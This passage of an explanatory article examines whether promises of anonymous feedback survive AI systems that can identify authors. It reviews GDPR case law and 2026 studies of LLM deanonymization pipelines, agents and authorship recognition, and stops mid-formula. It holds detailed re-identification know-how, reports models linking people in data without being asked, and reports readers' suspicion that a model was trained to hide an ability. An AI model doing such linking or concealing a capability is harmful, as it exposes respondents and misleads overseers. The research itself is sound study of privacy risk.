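# Honest feedback when AI can identify anonymous respondents

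## What "anonymous" means in a feedback channel

Organisations often want the opinions of people who could suffer for giving them. Employees know things about their managers that the managers' own superiors do not, and the author of a weak paper may later sit on the committee that decides the referee's grant. A feedback channel is any standing arrangement for collecting such opinions, and most channels make some promise about how respondents' names will be handled.

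The most familiar feedback channel is the engagement survey, in which an employer asks staff to score statements about their work and add comments. In upward feedback, employees assess their own manager. A hotline takes reports of misconduct by telephone or web form. In peer review, researchers judge a manuscript or grant application for an editor or funder. In an AI-led interview, a chatbot asks questions and follows up on the answers, so each person leaves a transcript instead of the line or two a survey would collect. AI developers also pay people, known as raters, to judge their models' output, and use the judgements to train and test those models.

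### Who holds the link

People who run feedback channels use the word "anonymous" loosely. A channel is anonymous if nobody, including whoever runs it, can link an answer to the person who gave it. It is confidential if someone can make the link but promises not to disclose it. Feedback is identified if the reader sees the name along with the answer.

By this standard, a lot of "anonymous" feedback is confidential. A scientific journal's editor knows who the anonymous referee is, having picked her, and a firm that pays a rater normally knows who he is. A hotline caller is anonymous if she never gives her name and nobody can trace the line, but if she tells the investigator her name on condition of secrecy, she has only a promise. An AI-led interview that starts from a company login is confidential at best.

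Sellers of survey software vary in how carefully they use the word "anonymous". Microsoft tells customers that surveys in its Viva Glint tool are not anonymous, because anonymous answers would severely limit its analysis of demographics and trends. Culture Amp offers a format it calls anonymous, in which everyone opens the same link and the company attaches no name, email address or employee number to the response. The University of Sussex assures staff in small teams that they remain anonymous, but its survey is really confidential, because each person gets a unique link that ties their answers to a faculty, school or division and lets the system send reminders to those who have not replied. 15Five shows nobody individual answers to its engagement surveys, but account administrators, and managers with a certain setting switched on, can read individual answers to its exit and onboarding surveys.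 An employee who has filled in engagement surveys for years could easily miss that these other surveys are identified.

In *Protecting Employee Voices*, Great Place To Work tells employers who buy its survey that no leader, manager or survey administrator gets raw individual data, and that it displays results only for groups of five or more. Five days after a survey closes, the company removes names, email addresses and personal identifiers. Until then, it can link responses to the people who gave them, so the survey is confidential rather than anonymous.

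After the fifth day, Great Place To Work no longer has a column of names, but clients can filter results by group, so some record of each respondent's group presumably survives along with the comments. The company does not call this anonymous. It writes "we do not promise true anonymity" because someone might identify themselves in a comment, for instance by starting a sentence with "As the only llama wrangler". It does say that nobody can identify an employee through the survey data "on its own". That assurance is narrower than it sounds, because a manager can compare the survey data with years of emails, meetings and grievances.

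Great Place To Work reminds employees to leave identifying details out of their comments. The standard wording in Microsoft's *How Viva Glint protects your privacy* gives the same advice and states that the employer receives write-in comments verbatim once at least ten people have answered a question. This advice assumes that respondents can tell which details identify them. They can tell that a job title does, but they mostly cannot tell when a turn of phrase or a combination of harmless facts does, and AI systems can now use both to find an author with little effort.

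### Details that narrow the field

A quasi-identifier is a detail that names nobody but narrows down who someone could be when combined with other details. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, gives an example in its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). On a busy street, many people wear black suits and many walk dogs, so neither detail identifies anyone, but only one person is doing both.

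Workplace surveys often ask for details that can identify a respondent. SHRM, the American association of human-resources professionals, reported in 2019 that department, title, salary level and years of service can be enough for a company to work out who answered and how. Employers have a legitimate reason to ask, because they want to find out whether, for example, new hires in one department are unhappier than the rest. Microsoft's definition of an anonymous survey allows demographic questions, so someone who answers through a shared link without giving a name may still be identifiable.

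Under European law, a person can be identified without being named, like the person on the street in the EDPB's example. The EDPB says that identifying someone means distinguishing them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently. A manager who concludes that a comment came from "the one who moved over from sales" has identified its author.

A manager can also learn what people think without knowing who filled in which form. The EDPB describes a survey in which a company tells a line manager only how many team members chose each score. If the whole team took part and nobody scored the company culture above 3 out of 5, the manager knows that every member is critical of it. The manager could infer this about a team of five or fifty, so a minimum group size does not prevent it.

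### The European test

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, does not apply to anonymous information, so employers and survey firms have good reason to care what counts as anonymous. Recital 26, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the regulation's articles, sets out the test. Deciding whether someone is identifiable means considering "all the means reasonably likely to be used" to identify them, whether by the organisation in charge of the data (the "controller") or by another person (VeraSafe, *Recital 26 Not applicable to anonymous data*). What is reasonably likely depends on objective factors such as the cost of identification and the time it takes, given the available technology and how it is developing.

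The phrase "or by another person" can be read strictly to mean that data are anonymous only if nobody could identify the individual. The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, rejected the strictest version of that reading in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025). The facts resemble an employee survey run with outside consultants. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, stepped in at the Spanish bank Banco Popular in 2017 and later invited the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they deserved compensation. After registering with proof of identity, 2,855 of them submitted 23,822 comments through an online form, and the system gave each comment a random code. The SRB staff who read the comments could not see who had written them. In June 2019 the SRB passed 1,104 comments,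 with their codes, to the consultancy Deloitte. Only the SRB could match the codes to authors, because Deloitte had no access to the register of names.

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, received five complaints that the SRB's privacy statement had never mentioned Deloitte. It sided with the complainants, arguing that coded comments are personal data no matter who holds them, as long as a key exists anywhere. The EU's General Court annulled that decision in 2023, and the Supervisor appealed.

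The Court of Justice accepted neither side's position in full. It held that an opinion, as an expression of a person's thinking, necessarily relates to the person who holds it, so every free-text comment in a feedback channel is information about its author. It also held that whether the author is identifiable, the other half of the legal question, depends on who holds the data. The comments remained personal data for the SRB, which had the key. They might not be personal data for Deloitte, provided that Deloitte could not undo the coding or identify the authors some other way, such as by cross-checking the comments against other information. If the data later pass to a third party who might well have the means to identify the authors, they count as personal for that transfer and for whatever the third party does with them.

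The Court's third finding was that when an organisation collects people's data, it must tell them who will receive it. The Court judged this duty from the collector's position, a point it also stressed in its press release. The SRB therefore could not justify not telling respondents about Deloitte by arguing that Deloitte saw no names. The Court sent the case back to the General Court to deal with a remaining plea, so the complainants had not yet won. Chiara (2025), in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach*, calls the outcome a Pyrrhic victory for the Supervisor and notes that the Court set no clear standard for which technical measures are good enough.

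In law, "anonymous" has come to mean anonymous to a particular holder of the data. A batch of comments can be anonymous data on a consultant's computer while the client keeps a list that names every author. For the people who wrote the comments, that channel is confidential rather than anonymous, because someone can link them to their answers and they have to trust that person's restraint.

Easier identification can change the result of the test, because whether a means of identification is reasonably likely to be used depends partly on cost, time and available technology. The Court had earlier excluded means that would take a disproportionate effort in time, cost and labour, so fewer means are excluded as that effort falls. The EDPB says that if the likelihood of identification rises above an insignificant level, data that used to be anonymous should count as personal again, and the controller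 is responsible for what it does with them. A file of comments that an employer correctly treated as anonymous in 2019 may therefore be personal data in 2026, even if the file has not changed.

The EDPB says AI will probably cut the time and cost of running re-identification techniques, especially agentic AI, which carries out multi-step tasks by itself. It sees a bigger obstacle in collecting the extra information a technique needs when that information is scattered or hard to reach, though AI may also speed up collection from public sources. An employer has less to collect than most, because the emails and documents it would compare with a comment are already on its own servers.

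The EDPB cautions against relying on an employer's lack of interest in finding out who wrote what, because a lack of motivation is hard to demonstrate and can change. It accepts that a legal prohibition can make identification unlikely if people obey it. But it does not treat a contractual ban, such as one in an employer's agreement with a survey firm, as equivalent, and wants it only as a complement to technical measures. It also tells controllers not to use "anonymous" or "de-identified" for data in which people are still identifiable. Great Place To Work's refusal to promise anonymity fits that rule, but its preferred term, "de-identification", may not if people can be identified from their comments.

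An anonymous survey is still legally possible. The EDPB suggests that answers to an opinion survey may be hard to link to anything else if they contain no demographic data that someone could trace back to a person. Tick-box scores with no department, tenure or comment box would come close to being anonymous, but the employer would learn much less from them.

The EDPB adopted its guidelines in July 2026 as a draft for public consultation, and the law they are based on is also under negotiation. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed narrowing the definition of personal data. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (October 2026) that the member states had agreed to keep the existing definition, but the European Parliament had not yet settled its position. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but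 raise privacy concerns* (2026), the member states also want new wording on when a person counts as identifiable.

### The argument in six premises

The law sets an organisation's duties, but the worry about AI and honest feedback is mainly about whether people will speak their minds, which the law does not determine. This worry rests on six premises.

1. The promise of anonymity rested on identification being expensive. Answers often contained enough to find their authors, but hardly anyone would take the trouble.
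2. AI has made identification cheap.
3. Respondents know this, or believe it.
4. As a result they answer less honestly.
5. Whoever reads the answers can neither see the loss nor correct for it.
6. Human oversight of AI systems depends on answers of this kind.

The first premise fits some channels better than others. In a confidential survey, the operator could always identify respondents, and a promise, perhaps backed by audits, protected them. Easier identification doesn't change what the operator can find out, but it changes a good deal for everyone else who reads the answers. A manager reading unsigned comments used to be able only to guess who wrote them. If an AI system can match those comments to their authors, she may now find out, even if the operator has kept every promise it made.

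The third premise does not depend on the second. Staff who wrongly believe that their employer runs comments through an AI system have the same motive for shading their answers (softening, omitting or reversing them for fear of the consequences) as staff who are right. If identification is easy but nobody has noticed, people keep answering honestly and take a risk they have not considered.

Distrust of surveys also predates today's AI. One executive told SHRM in 2019 that leaders who wanted to know who said what could easily find out with the technology of the time. According to the same article, some distrustful workers give a false title, salary level or length of service, while others give these correctly but describe their experience as better than it is. These are practitioners' opinions, unsupported by measurements. But if they are even roughly right, some workers were already shading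 their feedback, and the fourth premise has to be about the additional shading that AI causes.

The same two habits show why the fifth premise is plausible. A false length of service distorts the comparison between new and long-serving staff, and a 4 out of 5 from a frightened employee looks the same in the data as a 4 from a contented one. An analyst could adjust the average if she knew how many people shade their scores and by how much, but she can't learn that from the scores alone.

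The sixth premise holds to the extent that those who oversee AI have no comparable substitute for what raters and a developer's own staff are willing to tell them. An employer that stops trusting its survey can still ask employees in person, and SHRM's experts think the best leaders do that anyway.

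## How AI systems identify the author of an anonymous text

The second premise of the argument is that AI has made it easy to find out who wrote an unsigned answer. During 2026, several research groups tested this by giving AI systems texts without names and counting how often the systems identified the right person. The groups used forum posts, interview transcripts and peer reviews rather than employee surveys, and most of their subjects had left many traces on the public web, so the results apply only partly to a workplace.

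### Linking, guessing and recognising

Re-identification means linking an answer stripped of names back to the person who gave it. Attribute inference means only guessing facts about the author, such as age, job or home city. If a system concludes that a nurse in her fifties wrote a comment, it has not identified her unless the ward employs only one nurse of that age. Guessed attributes still serve as quasi-identifiers, so attribute inference is often a step towards re-identification, which then requires finding the person they fit.

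A system can also recognise an author by habits of wording, punctuation and sentence structure. This can lead straight to a name, without any guess about the author's age or job. Researchers in stylometry, the study of these habits to tell writers apart, usually try to exclude the influence of topic to test whether style alone is enough. Someone who only wants the name can use topic as well. Most experiments with current AI models let the model use both style and topic, which makes it hard to say how much of the result is due to style.

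The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found in 2000 that ZIP code, date of birth and gender were enough to single out 87% of the US population. In 2008 Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov used a few film ratings per person to link supposedly anonymous Netflix customers to public profiles on IMDb, a film site. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) explain in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* that pseudonymous accounts stayed mostly safe despite such results because an attacker needed either data already arranged in columns or many hours of a skilled investigator's time, which people spent only on high-value targets.

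### Extract, search, reason, calibrate

Lermen and colleagues built a four-stage system that works on ordinary prose. In the extract stage, a language model reads an account's posts and summarises whatever might help to identify its owner, such as jobs, places, interests and passing remarks about family. In the search stage, software converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and finds the closest matches in the candidate pool, the set of people who might be the author. In the reason stage, a language model compares these matches with the anonymous profile and picks one or none. In the calibrate stage, the system assigns a level of confidence to each match, so that its operator can decide how much confidence to require before accepting a name.

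Requiring a system to be more confident before it names an author usually raises its precision and lowers its recall. Precision is the share of named authors who are correct, and recall is the share of all authors whom the system correctly names. If a system looks at 100 anonymous profiles, names 50 authors and gets 45 right, its precision is 90% and its recall is 45%.

In their main test of the four stages, Lermen and colleagues used 987 people whose accounts they could verify because their biographies on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, linked to their LinkedIn profiles. A language model removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the Hacker News accounts, and the system then searched about 89,000 accounts for the one that matched each LinkedIn profile. At 99% precision, it found the right account for 45.1% of the profiles, compared with 0.1% for an adaptation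 of the Netflix method.

Most of the gain came from the reason stage. With extraction and search alone, recall at 99% precision was only 4.4%. Embeddings tend to rank the right person near the top of the list, but they are a poor guide to whether the top match is correct. A language model can detect that two profiles share several details that would rarely occur together.

This test started with a known person and looked for that person's unsigned writing. A manager trying to work out which of forty comments a particular employee wrote is doing the same.

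AI systems are much better at identifying people who have written more. Lermen and colleagues took 9,781 Reddit users who had discussed films both in a large general forum and in smaller specialist ones, treated each user's two sets of posts as if they came from different people, and had the system match them using film reviews alone. At 90% precision, it matched 3.1% of the users who had mentioned just one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. They also split 5,000 users' comment histories into two halves separated by a year, with at least a hundred comments in each half. The system matched about a third of those users at 99% precision, from a pool of 10,000. A two-line survey comment provides much less text than that, although a long AI-led interview comes closer.

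The best-known figures from Lermen and colleagues come from a separate experiment with no fixed pool of candidates. They gave an AI agent a summary of an anonymous profile and a web search tool, and asked it to identify the person. The agent correctly named 226 of 338 Hacker News users (67%). It named the wrong person 25 times, a precision of 90%, and otherwise mostly declined to answer. Running the agent cost between $1 and $4 per profile. On Reddit, it identified 13 of 25 academics at 72% precision, and 9 of 36 people who had asked a careers forum for résumé feedback at 90% precision. Lermen and colleagues think the careers group was harder to identify because many of them wrote about software work in general terms, without naming employers or projects.

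Everyone in the Hacker News experiments had willingly published the link between their account and their real name. They were anonymous only because of the researchers' editing, which left in employers, home towns and hobbies. People who want to stay hidden presumably reveal less, and Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall may be too high for real pseudonymous accounts. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should be similar for those accounts, since a well-calibrated system has no reason to guess more wildly about an average profile than about these. That is reasonable, but precision also depends on whether the author is among the candidates, and in the tests above the author always was.

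The models may have seen some of the Hacker News and Reddit posts in training. Lermen and colleagues can't rule this out, but they note that the results improved substantially when the models reasoned for longer, which would be odd if the models were only recalling the posts. Whether a model identifies someone by recall or by reasoning hardly matters to the person at risk.

### Links that nobody asked for

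Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, reused the Netflix data. They drew pools of 1,000 customers, gave AI agents a few of one customer's ratings with errors added to the scores and dates, and told the agents in plain language to find the matching record. With eight ratings, the agents and the 2008 method both succeeded more than 97% of the time. With only two, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 found the right customer in 79.2% of cases, against 56.0% for the older method, or 60.2% with a more forgiving setting. An agent running Anthropic's Claude 4.5 was right in 53.3% of cases, and its results varied a great deal from run to run. So on tidy data the improvement in accuracy was uneven. The agents clearly took less effort to use, because they needed only instructions, whereas somebody had to design and tune an algorithm for the older method.

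Ko and colleagues also tested whether AI models identify people when the user isn't trying to. They built pairs of ten-record tables with exactly one person in common, for example a purchase history and a log of anonymous product reviews. The user then asked a routine question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Claude 4.5 pointed out the shared person in 77% of these conversations, OpenAI's o4-mini in 40% and GPT-5 in 13%. When the user asked outright for anyone who appeared in both tables, the rates were 92%, 48% and 85%.

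An instruction to protect privacy cut the unrequested linking to 7% or less for every model, but it also lowered the models' success at the routine task by 5 to 10 percentage points.

Ko and colleagues acknowledge that their tables, with ten rows and one guaranteed overlap, are much simpler than real records. But the situation is easy to picture in an office. An HR analyst who wants to know whether complaints about workload rise with overtime might upload the survey comments together with the timesheets, and she may get a name along with the correlation. The EDPB warned against relying on an employer's lack of interest in who wrote what. This experiment is another reason for that caution, because someone with no interest in who wrote a comment may still find out.

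Ko and colleagues also ran agents on real traces. In 2006 the internet company AOL released its users' search histories with the names removed. The researchers selected 40 histories that kept returning to the same places, jobs or unusual interests, and let an agent search the web. For 10 of them, it proposed an identity that the researchers could corroborate by hand. They had picked the 40 out of roughly 1.6 million for being rich in clues, so the result does not show how many ordinary users an agent could identify. They also collected 30 privacy-relevant ChatGPT conversations and masked the names in them. An agent made one identification, which the researchers could confirm because the conversations came from their own group of at most 12 people.

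### Interviews conducted by an AI

The texts in this research that most resemble workplace feedback are interviews that Anthropic published in December 2025. An AI interviewer asked 1,250 professionals, including 125 scientists, how they used AI at work, and Anthropic removed some identifying details from the transcripts. Four teams have since tried to identify some of the interviewees.

The earliest study was *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026). Li used a language model to pick out the 24 scientists who had described published work in their interviews, then had an AI agent with web search look for matching publications. The agent reported very high confidence in seven cases, and Li accepted six after comparing the transcripts and publications herself. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes. Most papers have several authors, so linking an interview to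 a publication does not always identify the speaker, but some of the six publications were theses, which have a single author.

The AI interviewer had made the scientists easier to identify. It opened by asking them to describe a recent project, and when several gave only part of the story, its follow-up questions drew out details that together made the project easy to find. Some scientists later criticised colleagues, admitted doubts about their own technical skills, or described uses of AI that their institutions might not allow. Employees would want to keep such comments separate from their names, even though employers would hope to hear them in a candid interview.

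Li reported her findings to Anthropic the day after the release. The company replied that participants had agreed to the publication of their raw transcripts, and that it had advised them not to share identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It later edited the dataset description to clarify what participants had agreed to. But Li notes that the script for the general workforce interviews included an assurance that nothing participants shared would be "personally attributed" to them. A participant could easily have taken that as a promise of anonymity.

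Lermen and colleagues tried their web-search agent on 33 of the scientists. It named 11, and they judged 9 of those matches correct. In the other two, the transcript contradicted the named scientist's public record. Ko and colleagues confirmed six scientists but can't tell whether they are the same six as Li's, because neither team discloses names.

*AGENTDOXX* (Wen and Li, 2026) covered all 1,250 interviews. On the first pass, the system gave a high-confidence answer for 124, but 60 of those answers pointed to Anthropic's dataset rather than a person. Wen and Li then repeated the search up to four times for each remaining candidate and accepted a match only if the same person came up in at least three runs, with high confidence in at least two. That left 43 matches, or 3.4% of the interviews. Scientists were easier to match than the other groups.

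Nobody outside Anthropic can check any of these figures against a list of who was interviewed. Li's matches are probably the most reliable, because she compared them with long, technical documents that matched on methods, timelines and the make-up of the team. The repeated runs that Wen and Li relied on show that a system's answer is stable, but not that it is right, since a system could make the same mistake every time. The rule may also have excluded correct names that came up in only one or two runs.

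AgentDoxx, Wen and Li's later test suite, avoids the problem by using people whose identities they already knew. They chose 822 people who had introduced themselves on r/IAmA, a Reddit forum where people state who they are and invite questions. A language model read web pages that these people had linked to and wrote an imaginary interview with each of them about AI at work, modelled on Anthropic's. Wen and Li removed direct identifiers. Thirty volunteers who were shown a mix of these interviews and real ones told them apart 49.3% of the time, no better than chance.

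Wen and Li ran 15 configurations of AI models on the interviews. The best five suggested the right name for between 47.0% and 48.3% of the interviewees, though the models often suggested several people for one interview. Two of those five used models whose weights anyone can download. For the six strongest configurations, between 18% and 45% of all suggested names were right, compared with between 89% and 97% of the names in which a model expressed high confidence. A model's stated confidence would therefore give someone using such a system a fair idea of which names to believe.

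The searches mostly failed because there was no page to find. When the interviewee's name appeared anywhere in the search results, the model answered correctly 91% of the time, but even the best configuration found the name for only 53% of interviews. The differences between occupations fit this explanation. Averaged over all configurations, the models confidently and correctly named 51% of the professors and 6% of the actors. A professor's employer, research area and publications are all online and together identify one person, while an actor shares each credit with the rest of the cast.

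The gap between 48% and 3.4% is mostly due to differences between the two groups of people, though the stricter rule for the real interviews must account for some of it. Everyone in AgentDoxx had said who they were on Reddit, and a language model had written their interviews from facts on their own web pages. Many of Anthropic's interviewees probably had nothing comparable online. An employee survey differs from both, since most staff have little online and none of these experiments gave an AI system access to anything like a company's email.

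Wen and Li also switched off web search for four of the models. Three models with downloadable weights (Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash) still named between 15% and 28% of the interviewees, while the older GPT-4.1 Mini named 2.8%. When search was available, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash often searched for the right name before it had appeared in any result, using the web to check a name they had already produced from their training data.

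### Recognising a writer from one text

In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper pasted 125 words from an unpublished column into Anthropic's newly released Claude Opus 4.7 and asked who had written them. It named her as the most likely author. *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, published in The Argument, describes this and her other tests. Opus 4.7 also identified her as the author of a school progress report, a film review, and a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier. It needed about 500 words to identify her from a fantasy novel. She had switched off the features that let the model draw on past chats, and a friend got the same answer on his own computer. Models from OpenAI and Google mostly guessed other well-known writers, although OpenAI's model identified her from the film review and the essay.

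Other people soon tried it. FlowingData's *Writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026) and Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* (2026) both quote Megan McArdle, who ran the test for the Washington Post's opinion pages. Opus 4.7 needed 1,132 words of her unpublished science fiction novel to identify her, but as few as 124 words of the eulogy she gave for her mother, even after she removed the most specific biographical details. Piper and McArdle have both published a great deal under their own names. In *Claude knows who you are*, Stevens (2026) describes himself as one of the most minor personalities on the internet, but the model also reliably named him from two new paragraphs that touched on a martial art he had hardly ever mentioned online.

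Attempts to identify an author sometimes fail. When Piper tried passages by friends who publish little under their own names, the model could not name them. It guessed other members of the same circle of friends, including Piper herself, which suggests that it had recognised a style the group shares. A reader replying to Stevens under *Claude knows who you are*, on the discussion site LessWrong, reported four successes and four failures, and thought the successes were due more to topic than to style. Olli Järviniemi also reports mixed results in *A case study on truesight capabilities of Claude Opus 4.7*. The model recognised him exactly from some of his texts and not at all from others. From the rest, it seemed to infer only that the author was Finnish, and guessed other people.

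The ability then appeared to go away when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8. Stevens repeated his tests and found that the new model refused much more often and never named him correctly. Replies to his follow-up post, *Claude doesn't know who you are*, were again divided. One well-known blogger found that Opus 4.8 failed to identify him from a text that its predecessor had attributed correctly, but recognised him from 500 words of another. Some readers suspected that Anthropic had trained the model to hide an ability it still had. Others thought it had lost the ability as a side effect of some other change in training, and nobody outside the company could tell which explanation was right.

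Anecdotes like these can't show how common the ability is, since people with a surprising result are more likely to write about it. One of Piper's readers offered another reason for doubt. Piper had become known for asking AI models to guess authors, so a model might have learned to answer such questions with her name.

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, ran a controlled test on a much larger scale, using 15,136 peer reviews that 3,342 researchers had written for the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Neither the reviews nor who wrote each one had been made public, so no model could have memorised the answers. One of the team, Hal Daumé III, had been a program co-chair of the conference. With approval from his university's ethics board to study the reviews, he ran this part of the work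 himself, so his colleagues never saw them. Each model was given one review at a time and asked to name the author, without web search, a list of candidates or samples of anyone's writing.

Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55.5% of the reviews when small differences such as an abbreviated first name were allowed, and for 50.2% when the name had to match exactly. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 48.8%, Google's Gemini 4 Argon 37.7%, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol 22.3% and the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 5.4%. On a sample of 2,000 reviews, Fable 5.2's accuracy rose from 55% to 76% when Desai and colleagues added the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers to the request.

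These results address the objection of Piper's sceptical reader, because the reviewers were thousands of ordinary researchers, not people famous for a guessing game. They also show that whatever happened to Opus 4.8 did not last. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 refused more often than the other models in the study, but on fewer than 2% of all texts. They gave no name for about 6% or 7% of texts, including those where they answered that the author was anonymous.

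Desai and colleagues found that the models' confidence was a good guide to whether they were right, as in AgentDoxx. On recent public texts, Fable 5.2 was right 87% of the time when it put its confidence at 25% or more. Only 0.3% of all its answers were both wrong and given with a stated confidence of at least 80%.

### Whom a model can recognise

A model can recognise only people whose writing or work appeared in its training data. Desai and colleagues asked the models to rate how familiar they were with each person's name, from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 76% of the ICML reviews by people it rated 3, and none by people it rated 0. On Reddit, it found the username behind 31% of comments overall, 69% when the commenter had made more than 500 posts in the same forum over the past year, and 2% when the commenter had no earlier activity there. It correctly attributed 4% of short stories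 by writers without a profile on the book site Goodreads, and all of those by writers with more than 10,000 ratings there.

Machine-learning researchers are close to a worst case for anonymity. They publish constantly, their papers are free to read online, and the companies that build language models have every reason to train on them. Even among these researchers, senior people are easier to recognise. Desai and colleagues also tested reviews that six members of their own circle had written over the years. Opus 5.5 recognised the two most senior reviewers in 66% of their standard reviews, and the other four in 23%. Most employees of most firms have published far less than the least visible person in that group, so the 55% is not the chance that a model will recognise the author of a staff survey comment. For most staff, that chance is probably close to zero unless the model has other material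 to go on.

AI systems are getting better at identifying less familiar authors. When Desai and colleagues let Fable 5.2 reason for longer about Reddit comments, its success rate rose from 8% to 38% for accounts it rated only a little familiar. There were just 19 such accounts, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but the improvement fits the rest of the evidence. Longer reasoning made no difference for accounts it rated very familiar, about 90% of which it already recognised. Fable 5.2 also did much better than Opus 5.5, which had come out less than two months earlier.

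Longer texts are also easier to identify. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of stories over 4,000 words. Among reviews from the team's own circle, it correctly attributed 68% of standard reviews but only 31% of meta-reviews, which are much shorter summaries of other people's reviews. Only two people wrote the meta-reviews, so length may not fully explain the difference. Piper's 125 words and McArdle's 124 show that a short passage can be enough to identify a prolific writer, but for most people, a line or two in a comment box provides little evidence of who wrote it.

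It is less clear what the models are recognising. Desai and colleagues had each model list its reasons, and those given with correct answers tended to be about content, such as technical arguments and references to earlier work. In a separate set of published reviews from academic journals, Fable 5.2 identified 80% of reviewers who had cited their own papers and 17% of the rest. The team also tried to measure how often a model could identify an author from topic alone, using 34 recent research papers. Given five keywords, Opus 5.5 named one of the authors for 12% of the papers by guessing who worked on that subject. This rose to 53% when it had the title and abstract, and to 76% when it had the full text and was asked to name the author. So much of what looks like recognition by style is knowledge of who works on what. Subject matter plays less of a role in fiction, and Fable 5.2 attributed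 a new story in The New Yorker to Joyce Carol Oates, citing its clipped sentences as well as its theme.

A model's stated reasons are weak evidence. Piper thought the ones she got were often nonsense. Opus 4.7 told her, for instance, that supporters of effective altruism, a charitable movement, famously love the film she had reviewed. Desai and colleagues had Gemini check verifiable claims in the reasons that four models gave for 2,000 of the ICML reviews. It found support for 96% of the claims, but a claim can be true without being what led the model to the name.

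Removing job titles and project names from staff survey responses would not hide an employee's writing style, and the content could still identify her if the style were changed. For example, a complaint about a process that only her team uses would identify her however she worded it.

This kind of recognition fails completely when the model has nothing to connect a text to. In *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution*, Habib, Adewumi and colleagues (2026) gave three small open models blog posts from 2004 and asked which of up to 15 bloggers had written each one, identifying the bloggers only by arbitrary labels. With 15 to choose from, the models were right between 4.6% and 8.0% of the time, compared with 6.7% for random guessing. This result offers little reassurance about anonymity, because the models had no chance of doing better when the labels gave them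 no information about how each blogger writes.

Habib and colleagues found that their models identified authors consistently better when given a sample of each candidate's writing or a description of each candidate's style, although still not well enough to rely on. They also cite a 2024 experiment in which Huang and colleagues gave larger models one writing sample per candidate. On a score that combines precision and recall, OpenAI's GPT-4 reached 84%, GPT-3.5 reached 31% and the open model Mistral reached 11%. GPT-4 is now an old model. A model won't recognize the writing of an employee who has never published anything, but her employer has years of her emails and can supply the samples.

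## Why a small workplace is easier to search

An employer that can supply writing samples also has a short list of people who could have written a comment. An unsigned forum post can have millions of possible authors, but a comment in a departmental survey almost always came from someone in the department, and the employer can get all their names from the payroll.

### Counting the details

Mathematicians measure this kind of narrowing in bits. One bit halves the pool, so picking one person out of N takes log2(N) bits. That is about 5.3 bits for a department of 40 and about 16.4 bits for the 89,000 Hacker News accounts that Lermen and colleagues searched.

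A survey's demographic questions can supply most of the 5.3 bits needed to identify one person among 40. Suppose the 40 people are spread evenly across two offices, two genders and four bands of length of service. Office and gender supply one bit each, and length of service supplies two. Those four bits narrow the 40 people to two or three before anyone reads the comment.

Real departments don't divide so evenly. If one of the offices opened last year, nearly everyone there is a recent hire, so a manager who knows a respondent's office learns little more from their length of service. People in small groups are easier to identify. For example, if only one woman works in the smaller office, her office and gender are enough to single her out.

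Lermen and colleagues measured how much a smaller pool of candidate accounts helps a system that identifies people from text. They repeated their matching of LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts with smaller pools that always included the right account. The table gives recall at 90% precision for the system with its reasoning stage and for embedding search alone.

| Accounts in the pool | Bits needed to pick one | Recall with reasoning | Recall with search alone |
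|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 90.0% | 80.0% |
| 100 | 6.6 | 82.0% | 74.0% |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 68.3% | 47.6% |
| 10,000 | 13.3 | 63.2% | 40.3% |
| 89,000 | 16.4 | 55.2% | 26.6% |

With reasoning, the system gained about nine percentage points each time the pool shrank tenfold. Search alone gained more, and in pools of 10 or 100 it came within ten points of the full system. An employer searching among 40 people could therefore manage with a simpler and cheaper method than someone searching the web.

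These accounts had a long record of posts, however, and a small pool cannot make up for a lack of text or of knowledge about the candidates. When Habib and colleagues gave models only arbitrary labels for the candidates, the best model chose correctly from a pool of three only 43.3% of the time, compared with 33.3% for random guessing.

Similar candidates are harder to tell apart. Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, gave Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, the title and abstract of a scientific paper and five possible authors, and asked how likely each was to have written it. They took the smallest set of names that held at least half of the model's confidence. When the four wrong names came from unrelated fields, the set included the true author for 84% of papers. When they were specialists in the same field, this fell to 62%, or to 51% when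 the specialists were more closely matched. Members of one team share projects and jargon, so they are more like the specialists.

### When the author is not in the pool

Most of these experiments guaranteed that the right person was among the candidates. Desai and colleagues could not guarantee this when they gave Claude Fable 5.2 the public list of conference reviewers, because some reviewers had opted out of the list. The model had to choose from it anyway, so it could score at most 84.1%. It scored 76.1%, which means it named about nine in ten of the reviewers who were on the list.

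A manager who looks for a particular employee's comment faces the same problem, because the employee may not have written one. About 60% of employees answer surveys, according to an estimate in TechTarget's *Generative AI could make employee surveys truly anonymous*, and some of them presumably leave the comment box empty.

Lermen and colleagues give a formula for the effect on precision. Let π be the probability that the person has a match in the pool at all. Let r be recall among people who have a match, m the share of those people for whom the system picks a wrong match, and f the share of people without a match for whom it picks one anyway. Then:

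precision = πr / (πr + πm + (1 − π)f)

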